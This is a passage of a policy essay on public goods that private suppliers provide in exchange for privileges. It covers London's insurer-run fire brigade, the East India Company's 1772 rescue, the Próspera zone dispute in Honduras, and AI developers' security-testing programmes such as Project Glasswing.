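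Near misses are more informative. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years, while INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. INPO later blamed a weak safety culture at Davis-Besse and made every plant review its own safety culture.

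### Could a purely voluntary body do the same?

Expulsion from FINRA or the nuclear operators' institute can cost a member its business, and a public authority backs both bodies. Firms in both industries also suffer from one another's failures, though securities dealers do so only from some kinds. Fraud by one dealer may frighten investors away from all of them, but wide bid-ask spreads made money for the dealers as a group.

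The threat of expulsion has little force if a rule costs a firm more than membership is worth, because the firm can simply resign. If a trade body's seal of approval brings a firm $5 million of business a year and a new safety rule costs it $20 million, the firm will leave. INPO is formally voluntary, but nuclear operators stay because their insurer, NEIL, requires membership. Other voluntary bodies could hold their members the same way if insurers or large customers insisted on membership and firms had no good alternative, but few industries have an insurer with so much control. Competition law also limits expulsion, because members who agree to shut out a rival may be liable for it. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed a Texas dealer to pursue an antitrust claim against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to him without giving him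 a hearing.

**Public authority.** A voluntary body cannot create its own regulator, but it may work alongside an existing one. The regulator may then do less because the body exists. When American electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. From 2004 the SEC ran a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". An authority with full powers is also not enough if it does not look for problems, as the NASD's members found in 1990.

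**Shared losses.** Whether members suffer from one another's failures depends mostly on the industry. A voluntary body can use mutual insurance to make members share more of each other's losses, but the firms most likely to cause an accident are also likely to be the most expensive to insure, and may stay out. A shared reputation is not always enough to make self-policing work. After a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Its American trade association can expel members that do not comply, but the programme has relied more on pressure from other executives. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared American chemical firms and found that members had not improved their environmental performance faster than non-members.

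After Deepwater Horizon, the oil spill commission thought oil companies were exposed to one another's accidents in much the same way as nuclear operators. It recommended a safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry and had opposed stricter rules. In 2011 the industry instead created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

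A grantor can therefore ask who loses when a member breaks a rule. If the other members lose, a board of executives may enforce the rule strictly, as INPO's sometimes has. If customers or strangers lose, people from outside the industry should control the board, and the body should publish enough data for researchers like Christie and Schultz to check its work.

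## When the cost outgrows the privilege: London's fire insurers and the Imperial British East Africa Company

A supplier can do everything its grantor expected and still have to stop, because the cost of the duty can grow faster than the income that pays for it. A group of insurance companies ran London's main fire brigade from 1833, and in 1862 they told the government that they wanted to give it up. The Imperial British East Africa Company, which ran a territory under an 1888 charter, took on administration and defence that its trade could not pay for. It announced that it would withdraw from Uganda, and Britain took over.

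The London insurers had no charter, monopoly or levy. When a Home Office minister, T. G. Baring, presented a bill to replace their fire brigade in 1865, he told the House of Commons that the brigade had never had any official status, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Bill 153 second reading*). The companies ran it because it reduced their claims and advertised their business. They are therefore a borderline case of firms providing public safety in exchange for market position. They supplied a public good as a by-product of selling insurance, and the government had no privilege to take away when they decided to stop.

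### From many brigades to one

London's first fire insurer opened in 1680, fourteen years after the Great Fire. The early insurers hired Thames boatmen to put out fires and fixed metal plaques to the buildings they insured. By 1808 the companies had more than fifty engines in London. Rival companies' crews raced one another through the streets and then competed for scarce water. On 1 January 1833 ten companies merged their brigades into the London Fire Engine Establishment to save money, and others joined later. Its first superintendent was James Braidwood, who had run Edinburgh's brigade.

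London Fire Brigade's *Early fire brigades* finds little real evidence for the popular story that these firemen let a house burn if it had no plaque or a rival's plaque. Sillitoe (2022), in *Did Insurance Fire Brigades let uninsured buildings burn?*, reviewed what historians and contemporaries wrote about London. In the early 1690s Daniel Defoe described firemen working hard at fires "whether in houses insured or not insured". Company orders from several periods told crews to attend all fires, and some threatened to dismiss men who did not. The companies had good reason to give such orders, since a fire in an uninsured house could spread to an insured one next door.

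Some evidence does support the story that firemen stood back from buildings their own company had not insured. A magazine of 1840 claimed that in earlier times they had often refused to exert themselves at such fires. A law of 1707–8 rewarded only the first three engines to reach a fire, so a crew that came fourth and found no water had little reason to stay. Sillitoe tentatively concludes that some crews may have stood back in the early eighteenth century, and that the story may have begun then. Outside London, one company's rules of 1833 did forbid sending engines to uninsured property unless somebody had promised to pay the expenses.

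The story is therefore wrong about the London companies' orders, though it may be right about some of their men. The companies did favour insured property when they chose where to put stations. In the 1860s they had only 17, mostly in the centre, where the most valuable goods were. A parliamentary committee reported in 1862 that this was utterly inadequate for London as a whole. The brigade's managers agreed, but did not want to pay for stations where a fire would cost the companies little. Even Belgravia, a rich residential district, had poor cover. Distance from the nearest engine was probably a greater danger to an uninsured house than a crew that refused to help.

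### Who used the brigade without paying

By the early 1860s the brigade cost about £25,000 a year, up from £8,000. The companies recovered the money through premiums, so people who bought insurance also paid to protect those who did not. According to Hansard, Sir Minto Farquhar, who opposed charging the insurers more, told the Commons in 1865 that London had £900 million of property, of which no more than a third was insured.

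On those figures, insured owners paid about £83 a year for each million pounds of their property. If every owner had contributed, they would have paid about £28. For a house insured for £1,000, that is 20 pence a year instead of 7.

The figures are rough, and another member, Acton Ayrton, thought £900 million was about twice the true value. He also estimated that a charge of £35 per million pounds insured would raise no more than £10,000, which implies about £286 million of insured property. That would be nearly two-thirds of his lower total, so the free riders may have owned a third or two-thirds of London's property, depending on the estimate.

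The government was among those who relied on the insurers' fire brigade without contributing to it. When the Houses of Parliament burned in 1834, the companies told ministers that the buildings were uninsured and that they had fought the fire as a favour. They said that if they had to choose, they would save a customer's building first. Ministers did nothing. Parishes also relied on the brigade. An Act of 1774 required each London parish to keep a fire engine, but most neglected theirs. Hackney kept an efficient one for £500 a year, which cost its ratepayers a halfpenny in the pound. One or two insurers also contributed nothing to the brigade.

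### Tooley Street

On Saturday 22 June 1861 a fire started in a riverside warehouse near London Bridge, among jute, hemp, cotton and spices. London Fire Brigade's *The Tooley Street fire* describes how the fire spread through iron fire doors that someone had left open, although Braidwood had recommended keeping them closed. The tide was low, and the firemen had no water for nearly an hour. A falling wall killed Braidwood that evening. The fire took two weeks to put out and cost an estimated £2 million.

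A month later Thomson Hankey, a member of Parliament, put the insurers' share of the loss at £1 million, according to Hansard. All the companies together collected £350,000 a year in London premiums, so the fire had cost them nearly three years of that income, or as much as running the brigade for forty years.

Hankey explained why even a loss that large might not lead the companies to spend more on firemen. They based their premiums on the risk of fire, so if the number of fires doubled, the premiums would double too. After Tooley Street they raised their premiums and insisted that warehouses store goods more safely.

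The brigade cost only about 7 per cent of London premiums, so the companies could probably have kept paying for it. According to Baring, they thought it might be better to give up the brigade and, if necessary, charge more for insurance. A larger privilege may save a supplier that has run out of money, but it will mostly enrich one that has found something cheaper to do, so a grantor needs to know which it is dealing with.

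### Nearly four years to find a successor

By February 1862 a committee of the insurers had resolved to stop protecting London on the existing terms, according to Hansard. Later that year they asked the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, to relieve them of the brigade. The parliamentary committee recommended a new brigade under the police, but in February 1863 Grey still hoped to enlarge the existing system, according to Hansard. A year later he was negotiating with the Metropolitan Board of Works, the authority then building London's sewers. The Board was willing to run a brigade but refused to make ratepayers bear the whole cost.

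Ministers also bargained over the size of the brigade. Captain Shaw, Braidwood's successor, first asked for 575 men at £70,000 a year. The Home Office wanted to spend about £50,000, so he cut the plan to 416 men at £52,000. The Home Office refused that too, and he produced a third plan, for 350 men at exactly £50,000.

Parliament passed the *Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act 1865* that July, and the insurers kept their brigade running until the Board took over on 1 January 1866. They handed over their stations, engines and other equipment without compensation, and the Board took on their debts and the pensions they had already granted. Many of the first public firemen came from the insurers' brigade.

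The insurers kept the job of rescuing insured goods from burning buildings. The Act allowed them to set up a separate force for this at their own expense. This division was sensible because putting out a fire protects the whole street, while rescuing a customer's goods mainly benefits the customer and the insurer.

### Who paid after the handover

The Act gave the new brigade three sources of income. Each insurer had to pay £35 a year for every million pounds of London property it insured. The Treasury could contribute up to £10,000 a year, and the Board could collect a local property tax of up to a halfpenny in the pound. The middle column below uses Ayrton's estimate of what the insurers would pay and assigns the rest of the £50,000 to ratepayers.

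| Source | Insurers' brigade, early 1860s | Plan of 1865 | Income in 1875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | £25,000 | £10,000 | £18,093 |
| Treasury | none | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Ratepayers | none | £30,000 | £43,514 |
| Total | £25,000 | £50,000 | £71,607 |

The plan therefore saved the insurers about £15,000 a year. Harvey Lewis, a London member, proposed a levy of £87 10s per million, which would have kept the insurers' payment at £25,000. Farquhar replied that the companies were not obliged to provide a brigade, and that they might withdraw or raise premiums if Parliament charged them too much. The Commons rejected the higher rate by 61 votes to 16. A supplier that nobody can quickly replace can get better terms by threatening to leave. The Royal African Company had put similar pressure on Parliament over its forts.

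It is less clear who gained the £15,000. Ayrton argued that Londoners would end up paying whatever Parliament charged the insurers, because the companies would add it to premiums. If he was right, a lower levy mostly helped policyholders at the expense of ratepayers, though many people were both.

Ayrton also wanted to base the levy on premiums, so that the charge on a warehouse full of hemp would be higher than on an ordinary house of the same value. The government refused to change its compromise with the companies. Under the flat rate, owners of safe buildings subsidised owners of dangerous ones, and people without insurance still paid nothing towards the insurers' share. But the levy, unlike the property tax, covered goods in warehouses.

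It was also easier to check than the duty on African trade, because an insurer already keeps a record of every policy it sells. Each company had to send the Board a yearly return, and its secretary had to declare that he had compared the return with the books. The Board's officers could inspect the books, and a company that sent no return could be fined £5 a day.

The levy was a share of the value insured, so it grew without any new decision by Parliament. The £18,093 that insurers paid in 1875 implies about £517 million of insured property. The same rate still applied in 1907, according to Hansard (1907), and the clause remains in the *Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act 1865*. The Treasury's contribution was capped and stayed at £10,000.

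### The successor runs short too

By 1876 the Board had 49 stations and 396 officers and men, up from the 17 stations and 130 men it took over from the insurers. Its chairman, Sir James Hogg, told the Commons that serious fires had fallen from 326 in 1866 to 163 in 1875, although the total number of fires had risen, according to Hansard. The Board was defending its own record, and the brigade decided which fires counted as serious. Still, the fall was large enough to suggest that the extra stations helped.

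Charles Ritchie, who represented part of the East End, gave less favourable figures in the same debate. The Board had also taken over 106 street ladders for rescuing people, each of which needed a man at night. After sickness and leave, that left only 164 men for fires at night, compared with 175 under the insurers and the parishes together. The new brigade covered 120 square miles, up from the old brigade's 10.

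In 1872 Shaw had asked for 931 men at a cost of £120,000. Hogg answered that the Board could not do more with a halfpenny tax, and the Home Secretary agreed that it had already spent more than its income. Ten years after the cost of fighting London's fires exceeded what the insurers wanted to pay, it also exceeded the income that Parliament gave the Board, which had replaced them.

### Leaving a territory

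The insurers had a reason to keep their engines going while ministers argued, because they would have had to pay for the fire damage if the brigade had stopped. A company that leaves a territory stops paying for most of what happens there, so it has much less reason to keep the service going until a successor arrives. The East Africa company's announcement that it would leave Uganda therefore put a different kind of pressure on Britain than the insurers' letter did. A government in that position has to decide quickly whether to pay the company to stay, send its own officials or accept that nobody will do the work.

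A handover of fire engines and stations also changes little for the people whose houses they protect, except who pays. When Britain took over from the company, the people the company had governed came under the rule of a foreign state and did not get their own government back. Like earlier chartered companies, the company owed its duty to its home ruler, so a takeover could satisfy both of them without being any better for the people governed. If a supplier has promised people protection, or holds their land or taxes, the handover terms should specify which of those obligations its successor must honour. Those people also need a way to enforce the obligations, since the company will be gone.

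### What to write at the start

A grantor can estimate in advance when a duty will cost more than its privilege brings in. If the cost grows at a rate g each year and the income at a rate h, the cost catches up after

years = ln(income ÷ cost) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))

Suppose a privilege brings in £30,000 a year and the duty costs £20,000 (the figures are invented). If the cost grows by 4 per cent a year and the income by 1 per cent, the surplus disappears in about 14 years. A 25-year grant therefore needs a review well before year 14. The contract can require the supplier to publish both figures every year, and require a review once the cost reaches, say, 80 per cent of the income. The grantor can then reduce the duty, enlarge the privilege or prepare to take over while the supplier can still pay its staff.

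The supplier should also build up a reserve that lasts until somebody else is ready:

reserve = yearly cost of the duty × years needed for the handover

London's handover took almost four years from the first warning, so a reserve to cover it at £25,000 a year would have been close to £100,000. If a successor had already been chosen, one year and £25,000 might have been enough. The reserve has to grow with the cost of the duty, because a year's money set aside when the brigade cost £8,000 would have lasted less than four months by 1862. An independent trustee should hold the reserve, because otherwise a supplier in trouble will spend it or lose it to creditors.

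A notice period has to be as long as the grantor needs to replace the supplier, including the time to pass a law and find the money. The clause might read: "The supplier must give two years' notice and maintain the service at its current standard until the successor takes over." A supplier that plans to leave has little reason to repair equipment, so the grantor should inspect the equipment when the notice arrives. Suppliers will ask for a better privilege in return for a long notice period, since they may lose money throughout it.

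The contract should give the grantor the right to take over buildings and equipment, and should set a price or a formula for one. London's insurers gave theirs up for nothing, but Parliament would have had little time to bargain if they had refused. Staff need separate terms, because a grantor cannot transfer people as it transfers engines, and any promises that persuade them to move should be legally binding before they do. Ritchie said that Shaw's men had joined the new brigade after the Board approved a pension fund and annuities for widows, which it then failed to provide. He said that 637 men had left by 1876, and put the cost of training each one at £100. Hogg confirmed that there was no pension system.

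Naming a successor is of little use if it cannot do the work. Baring pointed out that if London's insurers gave up, the parishes would be responsible under the Act of 1774. Yet some parish engines were no larger than garden engines, and one member said they were all out of order. A grantor can test its successor by making it run part of the service for a few days each year, and should decide beforehand how the successor will be paid. If no other body can take over, the grantor may have to pay the original supplier to carry on, as Britain did when it rescued the East India Company.

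## When the state rescues the supplier or withdraws the privilege: the East India Company and Próspera

In the summer of 1772 the East India Company ran out of money while it was governing Bengal, a province of perhaps 30 million people. Nobody else was ready to take over the work, so Britain could not credibly threaten to end the company's privilege, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million. Honduras did end a supplier's privilege in 2022, when it repealed the law under which an American company was running the Próspera zone on a Caribbean island. It had not agreed a price with the company, which demanded billions of dollars.

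### The revenue of Bengal

In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. In return the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year, about £325,000, and took charge of defence. Robert Clive obtained the grant without a mandate from the directors in London to ask for it, according to CEI's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026), an article from an American free-market think tank. The local ruler's officials kept running the courts and collecting the taxes until 1772, so the Company had the income seven years before it took direct responsibility for justice. The Company stopped paying the emperor in the early 1770s, when he could not force it to pay.

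The British government also wanted a share, and from 1767 the Company owed the Treasury £400,000 a year. Its shareholders, who had heard Clive's forecast of a yearly surplus of £1.65 million, raised their dividend from 6 per cent to 12.5 per cent over the next few years. This added £208,000 a year on £3.2 million of share capital. Adam Smith calculated that the Treasury payments and the higher dividend together cost the Company £608,000 a year more than it had paid before 1765. The forecast surplus could have covered this easily, but military spending in India consumed much of it.

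### The famine of 1769–70

The rains failed in Bengal, and by early 1770 people were starving. The usual figure of ten million deaths comes from Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772 and told the Company's directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He had been in Madras during the famine, and nobody had counted the population beforehand. The historian Rajat Datta argues that little more than a million died, partly because the east of the province largely escaped.

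Historians also dispute how much of the famine was the Company's fault. It did not cause the drought, and local officials still collected the taxes on its behalf. But W. W. Hunter, a colonial official who searched the district records a century later, found that the Company had waived less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the famine year and then raised the tax by 10 per cent for the next. Adam Smith thought that restrictions its employees had placed on the rice trade might have turned a shortage into a famine.

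The most damaging evidence comes from Hastings's own figures, which show that the Company collected 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69, 14.0 million in 1770–71 and 15.7 million in 1771–72. If a third of the people had died in the famine, each survivor was paying about 55 per cent more in 1771–72 than in 1768–69. If 1.2 million of the 30 million had died, each was paying about 7 per cent more. Hastings admitted that the Company had kept the revenue up by force, and one method was to charge villagers the tax their dead neighbours owed.

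None of this breached the Company's bargain with Britain. The fixed yearly payment gave the Company another reason to keep collecting and gave ministers a reason not to ask how the Company raised the money.

### Why Parliament paid

In June 1772 a London bank failed after one of its partners speculated against East India stock and lost. Lenders across Britain called in their money, and the Company could no longer borrow to cover its debts. It was behind on payments to the Treasury and customs and owed the Bank of England a large sum. It had also accepted more than £1.2 million of bills from India, many from employees who had paid their Indian fortunes into the Company's treasury there in exchange for a promise of payment in London. Unsold tea weighing about 17 million pounds lay in its warehouses.

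The loan of £1.4 million equalled three and a half years of the Company's payments to the Treasury. Those payments made up about 4 per cent of the government's income of roughly £10 million, and a bankrupt company would have paid nothing. It would also have left tens of thousands of soldiers in India without wages, and Bengal open to any rival power. Ministers believed the state had a right to the territory, but they had no officials to govern it.

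The rescue cost the Treasury more than the loan, because Parliament also released the Company from its annual payment of £400,000. In exchange, Parliament capped the dividend at 6 per cent until the Company had repaid the loan, which it did before the end of the decade. The cap mattered because shareholders had been taking 12.5 per cent shortly before the Company needed help, and investors who expect a rescue have little reason to leave a reserve in the business.

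Parliament also enlarged the Company's privilege. The Tea Act of 1773 refunded the British duty on tea sent to America and let the Company sell it there through its own agents. As CEI points out, this undercut the colonial merchants and helped provoke the Boston Tea Party. Extending the privilege had seemed cheaper than lending the Company more money because the cost fell on people who had no vote in Parliament.

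The Regulating Act of the same year gave the government its first real power over the Company's rule in India. Parliament named Hastings the first governor-general, chose the four councillors who sat with him, and set up a royal court in Calcutta. The directors had to show ministers their correspondence about revenue, government and war. Parliament also raised the shareholding needed for a vote from £500 to £1,000, which was supposed to keep out people who bought a few shares to influence appointments.

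These reforms left it unclear who was responsible. The councillors could outvote Hastings, and for two years a majority of them did. CEI adds that his task was to maximise revenue so that the Company could repay the loan. CEI uses this history to argue against government stakes in companies today, but Parliament did have a conflict of interest, because it was now both a creditor of the Company and the only body that could stop it from overtaxing Bengal.

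### Taking the privilege away in pieces

It took Parliament another 85 years to remove the Company from power.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on government and war |
| 1793 | Renewed the Company's privileges for 20 years |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, but left it the China trade and tea |
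| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and closed its commercial business |
| 1853 | Renewed its right to govern without a fixed term, and opened its civil service to competitive examination |
| 1858 | Transferred the government of India to the Crown, after the rebellion of 1857 |

By 1858 ministers had been supervising Indian government through the Board of Control for 74 years. This allowed the state to take over the Company's administration and army as working organizations, which it could not have done in 1773.

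The shareholders did well out of the settlement of 1833. Parliament guaranteed them 10.5 per cent a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, and kept the right to buy them out after 40 years at twice the stock's face value. Over four decades they received about £25 million in dividends, and then £12 million for their stock when Parliament bought them out in 1874. The dividends came out of Indian taxes, so the people the Company had governed paid for Parliament to buy back the privilege it had granted.

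### A zone with its own law

In 2013 Honduras amended its constitution and passed a law to create self-governing economic zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), from a tribunal at the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, sets out the terms. Each zone ran its own administration, but national law still governed defence, foreign relations, elections, passports and the application of justice. A national committee and an official called the technical secretary were to govern each zone.

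Honduras Próspera, a company registered in Delaware, applied in December 2017 for a zone on the island of Roatán, where it had secured rights to 188 acres. The committee approved the application the same day. The zone's charter offered low taxes and provided for its own police, prosecutors and prisons. The company planned to make its money from fees for what it called "governance-as-a-service" and from developing land.

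The zone's most unusual public function is its system of private courts. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* explains that arbitration normally requires both sides to agree to it, but in Próspera it is the default. The 2013 law required binding arbitration for disputes about contracts and property. The charter gave a standing arbitration provider authority over almost any dispute in the zone, including claims against the zone's own officers, unless the parties' contract says otherwise. Honduras Próspera, the zone's developer, set up that provider with several American judges and legal scholars, so a resident with a complaint against the zone may have to take it to a body the developer helped to found.

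Investors received unusually strong promises that the rules would last. Even if Honduras repealed the law, it would stay in force for at least ten years for investors with a stability agreement. Honduras Próspera signed such an agreement with the zone's technical secretary in March 2021, to run until January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal, whichever came first. The company also claims a 50-year guarantee, because Honduras promised one to Kuwaiti investors in a treaty and promised American investors treatment as good as anyone else's. Honduras says that the stability agreement does not bind it.

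### Repeal, ruling and claim

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and Congress repealed the law the following April. Under the agreement's terms, Próspera's protection would have lasted until April 2032. Congress also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that change needed a second vote in the next session and never took effect.

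In September 2024 the Supreme Court held that both the law and the constitutional articles behind it were unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the decision was unanimous, while Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026) reports a majority. The judges also voted eight to seven to apply the ruling back to the zones' creation, which meant that Próspera's privilege had never lawfully existed.

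The company had taken its case to the World Bank's centre in December 2022. The claim is usually reported as about $10.7 billion, and El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) still gave that figure in June 2026. Honduras Próspera now asks for much less. In its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), it asks the tribunal either to restore its rights or to award $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for harassment and damage to reputation. That is about ten times the $166 million in capital it had raised. The larger sum remains as an expert's estimate that the business plan would have been worth $10.6 billion on average if Honduras had let the company carry it out. The difference between the reported claim and the current one is about $9 billion, in a country that produces less than $40 billion a year.

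Honduras has lost the early rulings. It argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts first. In ICSID's decision, the tribunal found that Honduras had given up that condition by signing a trade agreement with the United States, which requires investors to waive local proceedings before going to arbitration. Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024, but La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) notes that this did not stop the cases already under way. Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026) reports that her successor, Nasry Asfura, signed up again in March 2026 to reassure investors, and that membership took effect on 16 August. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) records objections from indigenous and human rights groups, who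 say the system puts foreign capital ahead of collective rights.

On 19 March 2026, the tribunal refused to hear Honduras's remaining objections separately (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*, 2026). It thought them too intertwined with the merits, according to Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026).

The zone, meanwhile, has kept operating. On 15 September 2026 it swore in a "civil prosecutor", whose job includes enforcing its rules before the arbitration provider and collecting unpaid taxes. The state's attorney responded with a criminal complaint against him and the official who swore him in, accusing them of treason and usurping public functions (El Heraldo, *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*). On 22 September the company proposed talks, first on which rules now apply to its investment and then on a settlement that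 would preserve the investment. The state's attorney said he was willing to listen but had to enforce the Supreme Court's ruling. By October 2026 there was no award or settlement.

Asfura belongs to the party that created the zones. *Próspera Under Attack*, an article in the partisan, pro-company newsletter Stone Cold Truth, expresses bewilderment that his government has not protected the company and blames one official. The court's ruling is a simpler explanation. Although a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy, he cannot easily restore a privilege that the highest court has declared void from the start.

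### The case for the zone and against it

The company argues that because Honduras is poor, corrupt and politically unstable, investors would not fund long projects there without protection from the next government. It points to Dubai's financial centre, which has its own commercial law, as proof that such zones can work. It also claims to have created thousands of jobs and brought running water and English classes to the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock. These claims need independent checking because the company is a party to a lawsuit and is describing its own record. Its argument about fairness is stronger. Honduras invited foreigners to invest on stated terms, Honduran courts had upheld the zones before 2024, and the company spent money on that basis.

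Opponents answer that Honduras had no right to make the promises. PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an activist account, reports that the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the zones in October 2012 and that Congress removed four of the judges that December. The new version passed the next month. Opponents also say that nobody properly consulted Crawfish Rock, and that the committee in charge of the zones consisted of people loyal to Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress before becoming president of Honduras. An American court later convicted him of drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him. The company, in turn, complains that Castro's side packed the court that ruled against the zones.

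Both complaints may be justified, and if so they weaken each other's legal conclusions. But an investor in 2017 could have known about the removal of the judges. A privilege that passes only after judges who opposed it are removed is likely to last only as long as its sponsors hold power, whatever term the contract sets. The company was protected by a constitution, a statute, an agreement and several treaties, yet the first change of government ended its plans, though it may still receive money under the treaties.

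### The revocation dilemma

A privilege does little to discipline a supplier unless the grantor can revoke it, but the supplier will invest little if revoking it is easy. Some invented figures illustrate this tradeoff.

Suppose a project costs £100 million and the privilege then earns £12 million a year indefinitely. Investors want 8 per cent. If there is a constant yearly chance that the government will revoke the privilege without paying anything, the privilege is worth

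value = yearly income ÷ (required return + yearly chance of revocation)

With no risk of revocation, that is £150 million, and the project goes ahead. If the risk is 5 per cent a year, it falls to £92 million and nobody invests. The investors can accept a risk of at most 4 per cent a year.

Now suppose the project is running and the supplier can save £10 million by neglecting its duty, with a one in five chance that the government will catch it and withdraw the privilege. Withdrawal would cost the supplier £150 million, which averages £30 million at those odds, so it does its work. If the government would have to pay £120 million in compensation, the supplier's average loss falls to £6 million and neglect becomes profitable. Neglect is also profitable without compensation if the supplier is sure that the government needs it too much to act, as the East India Company could be in 1773.

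A fixed term lets a privilege end without anyone revoking it. In the example, a term of a little over 14 years would repay investors who were certain that the government would honour it. If the risk of revocation is 2 per cent a year, the term must be more than 18 years, and at 4 per cent no term is long enough. Governments with a reputation for breaking promises therefore have to offer longer grants, which outlast more elections and give more opponents a chance to end them. Próspera's disputed 50 years are an extreme case. A fixed term also does little to discipline the supplier in the middle years, and towards the end the supplier stops making investments it will not have time to recoup.

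**Periodic renewal** gives the grantor regular chances to change the terms. At the East India Company's 20-year renewals after 1793, Parliament could remove one part of the privilege and see how the change affected trade and government. Each renewal also invites lobbying, and many members of Parliament held the Company's stock. Between renewals, the grantor has to build an alternative to the supplier, as Britain did with the Board of Control. Investors will count on the current period and discount later ones, so the first period has to be long enough to repay most of their investment.

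**Agreed compensation** deals most directly with the risk that a government changes its mind. A contract could say: "If the government ends this grant for any reason other than the supplier's failure, it will pay the supplier's audited investment, less what the supplier has recovered, plus compound interest of 8 per cent a year." Investors in the example would then earn at least their required return whenever the government revoked the grant. If Próspera had spent all $166 million six years before payment and recovered none of it, Honduras would have owed about $263 million under such a clause, roughly a sixth of what the company now claims, and could have considered that sum before it voted.

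A formula based on cost rewards padded spending, so somebody independent has to audit the accounts from the first year. It also lets the government wait to see which ventures succeed and buy only those at cost, while investors bear the losses on the rest. A risky venture would therefore need a premium above cost, or a guaranteed period before the government could buy it. Parliament's settlement of 1833 instead overpaid shareholders, giving them twice the face value of their stock, and made people who had not agreed to the privilege pay for it.

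The clause must also distinguish a change of policy from a failure to perform. A supplier that fails should receive little or nothing for the lost privilege, though it should still get a fair price for equipment its successor will use under the handover terms. Each side will have a reason to misdescribe what happened. For example, a government that has changed its mind can save money by alleging failure. The contract therefore needs a measurable duty and a judge whom neither side appoints alone. Honduras had no reason to trust Próspera's own arbitration provider to decide the zone's future.

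## Testing and security that AI developers already supply

AI developers already do some of the work that a government might otherwise have to buy or reward. They test their models for dangerous abilities, search other people's software for security flaws and tell one another about threats. Governments have not had to offer them a monopoly or a levy in return. Before granting a privilege to a body such as the planned AI standards body, a government should find out what work it already gets for nothing and where that work falls short.

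### Which parts are public goods

A fix to shared software is the clearest example of a public good in AI safety. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. Once its maintainers publish a fix, every user can install it, including those who paid nothing to find the flaw.

Test methods are also public goods once published, but individual test questions become less useful if a developer trains a model on them, because a high score no longer proves much. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suspects that this may have happened with some cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers therefore have to keep some questions secret and keep paying for new ones.

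Any number of firms can use the same warning about a threat, but whoever has it can easily keep it private. Sometimes they should, because publishing a warning about an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers. Firms therefore tend to share these warnings within a club.

Other security work mostly benefits whoever pays for it. A bank that scans its own code gets most of the benefit, and a developer can withhold its model from anyone who doesn't pay. A developer that tests its own product takes ordinary care, as a carmaker does, and avoids lawsuits and embarrassment. But a dangerous model can also harm people who never used it, so a developer that considers only its own losses will test too little.

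### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it generally. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations would find and repair flaws before attackers had equally capable models. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

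Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In August it committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits cost the supplier less than their face value. If a dollar of credits costs Anthropic 40 cents to provide (an invented figure), the full $100 million would cost it $40 million. Credits also pay only for the model's work, not for the people who have to check and repair what it finds.

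By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

In October Anthropic raised its count to at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the figures come from a survey of only some partners, and that Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times larger. Outsiders cannot check either claim without the partners' records.

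Most of the 129,000 flaws were probably in the partners' own products. If so, the programme has mainly subsidised work that large companies had good reason to pay for themselves. Their customers benefit too, and millions of people depend on systems that some of the partners run. But the case for outside support is stronger for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and Anthropic's own scans of it account for only about 4 per cent of the flaws.

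Anthropic gains customers from Glasswing. Once their credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million it writes. In May, the company also released Claude Security, a product that scans a business's code and suggests repairs. By August, the scans ran on a stronger model, Mythos 5. Business customers receive the results but cannot use the model directly.

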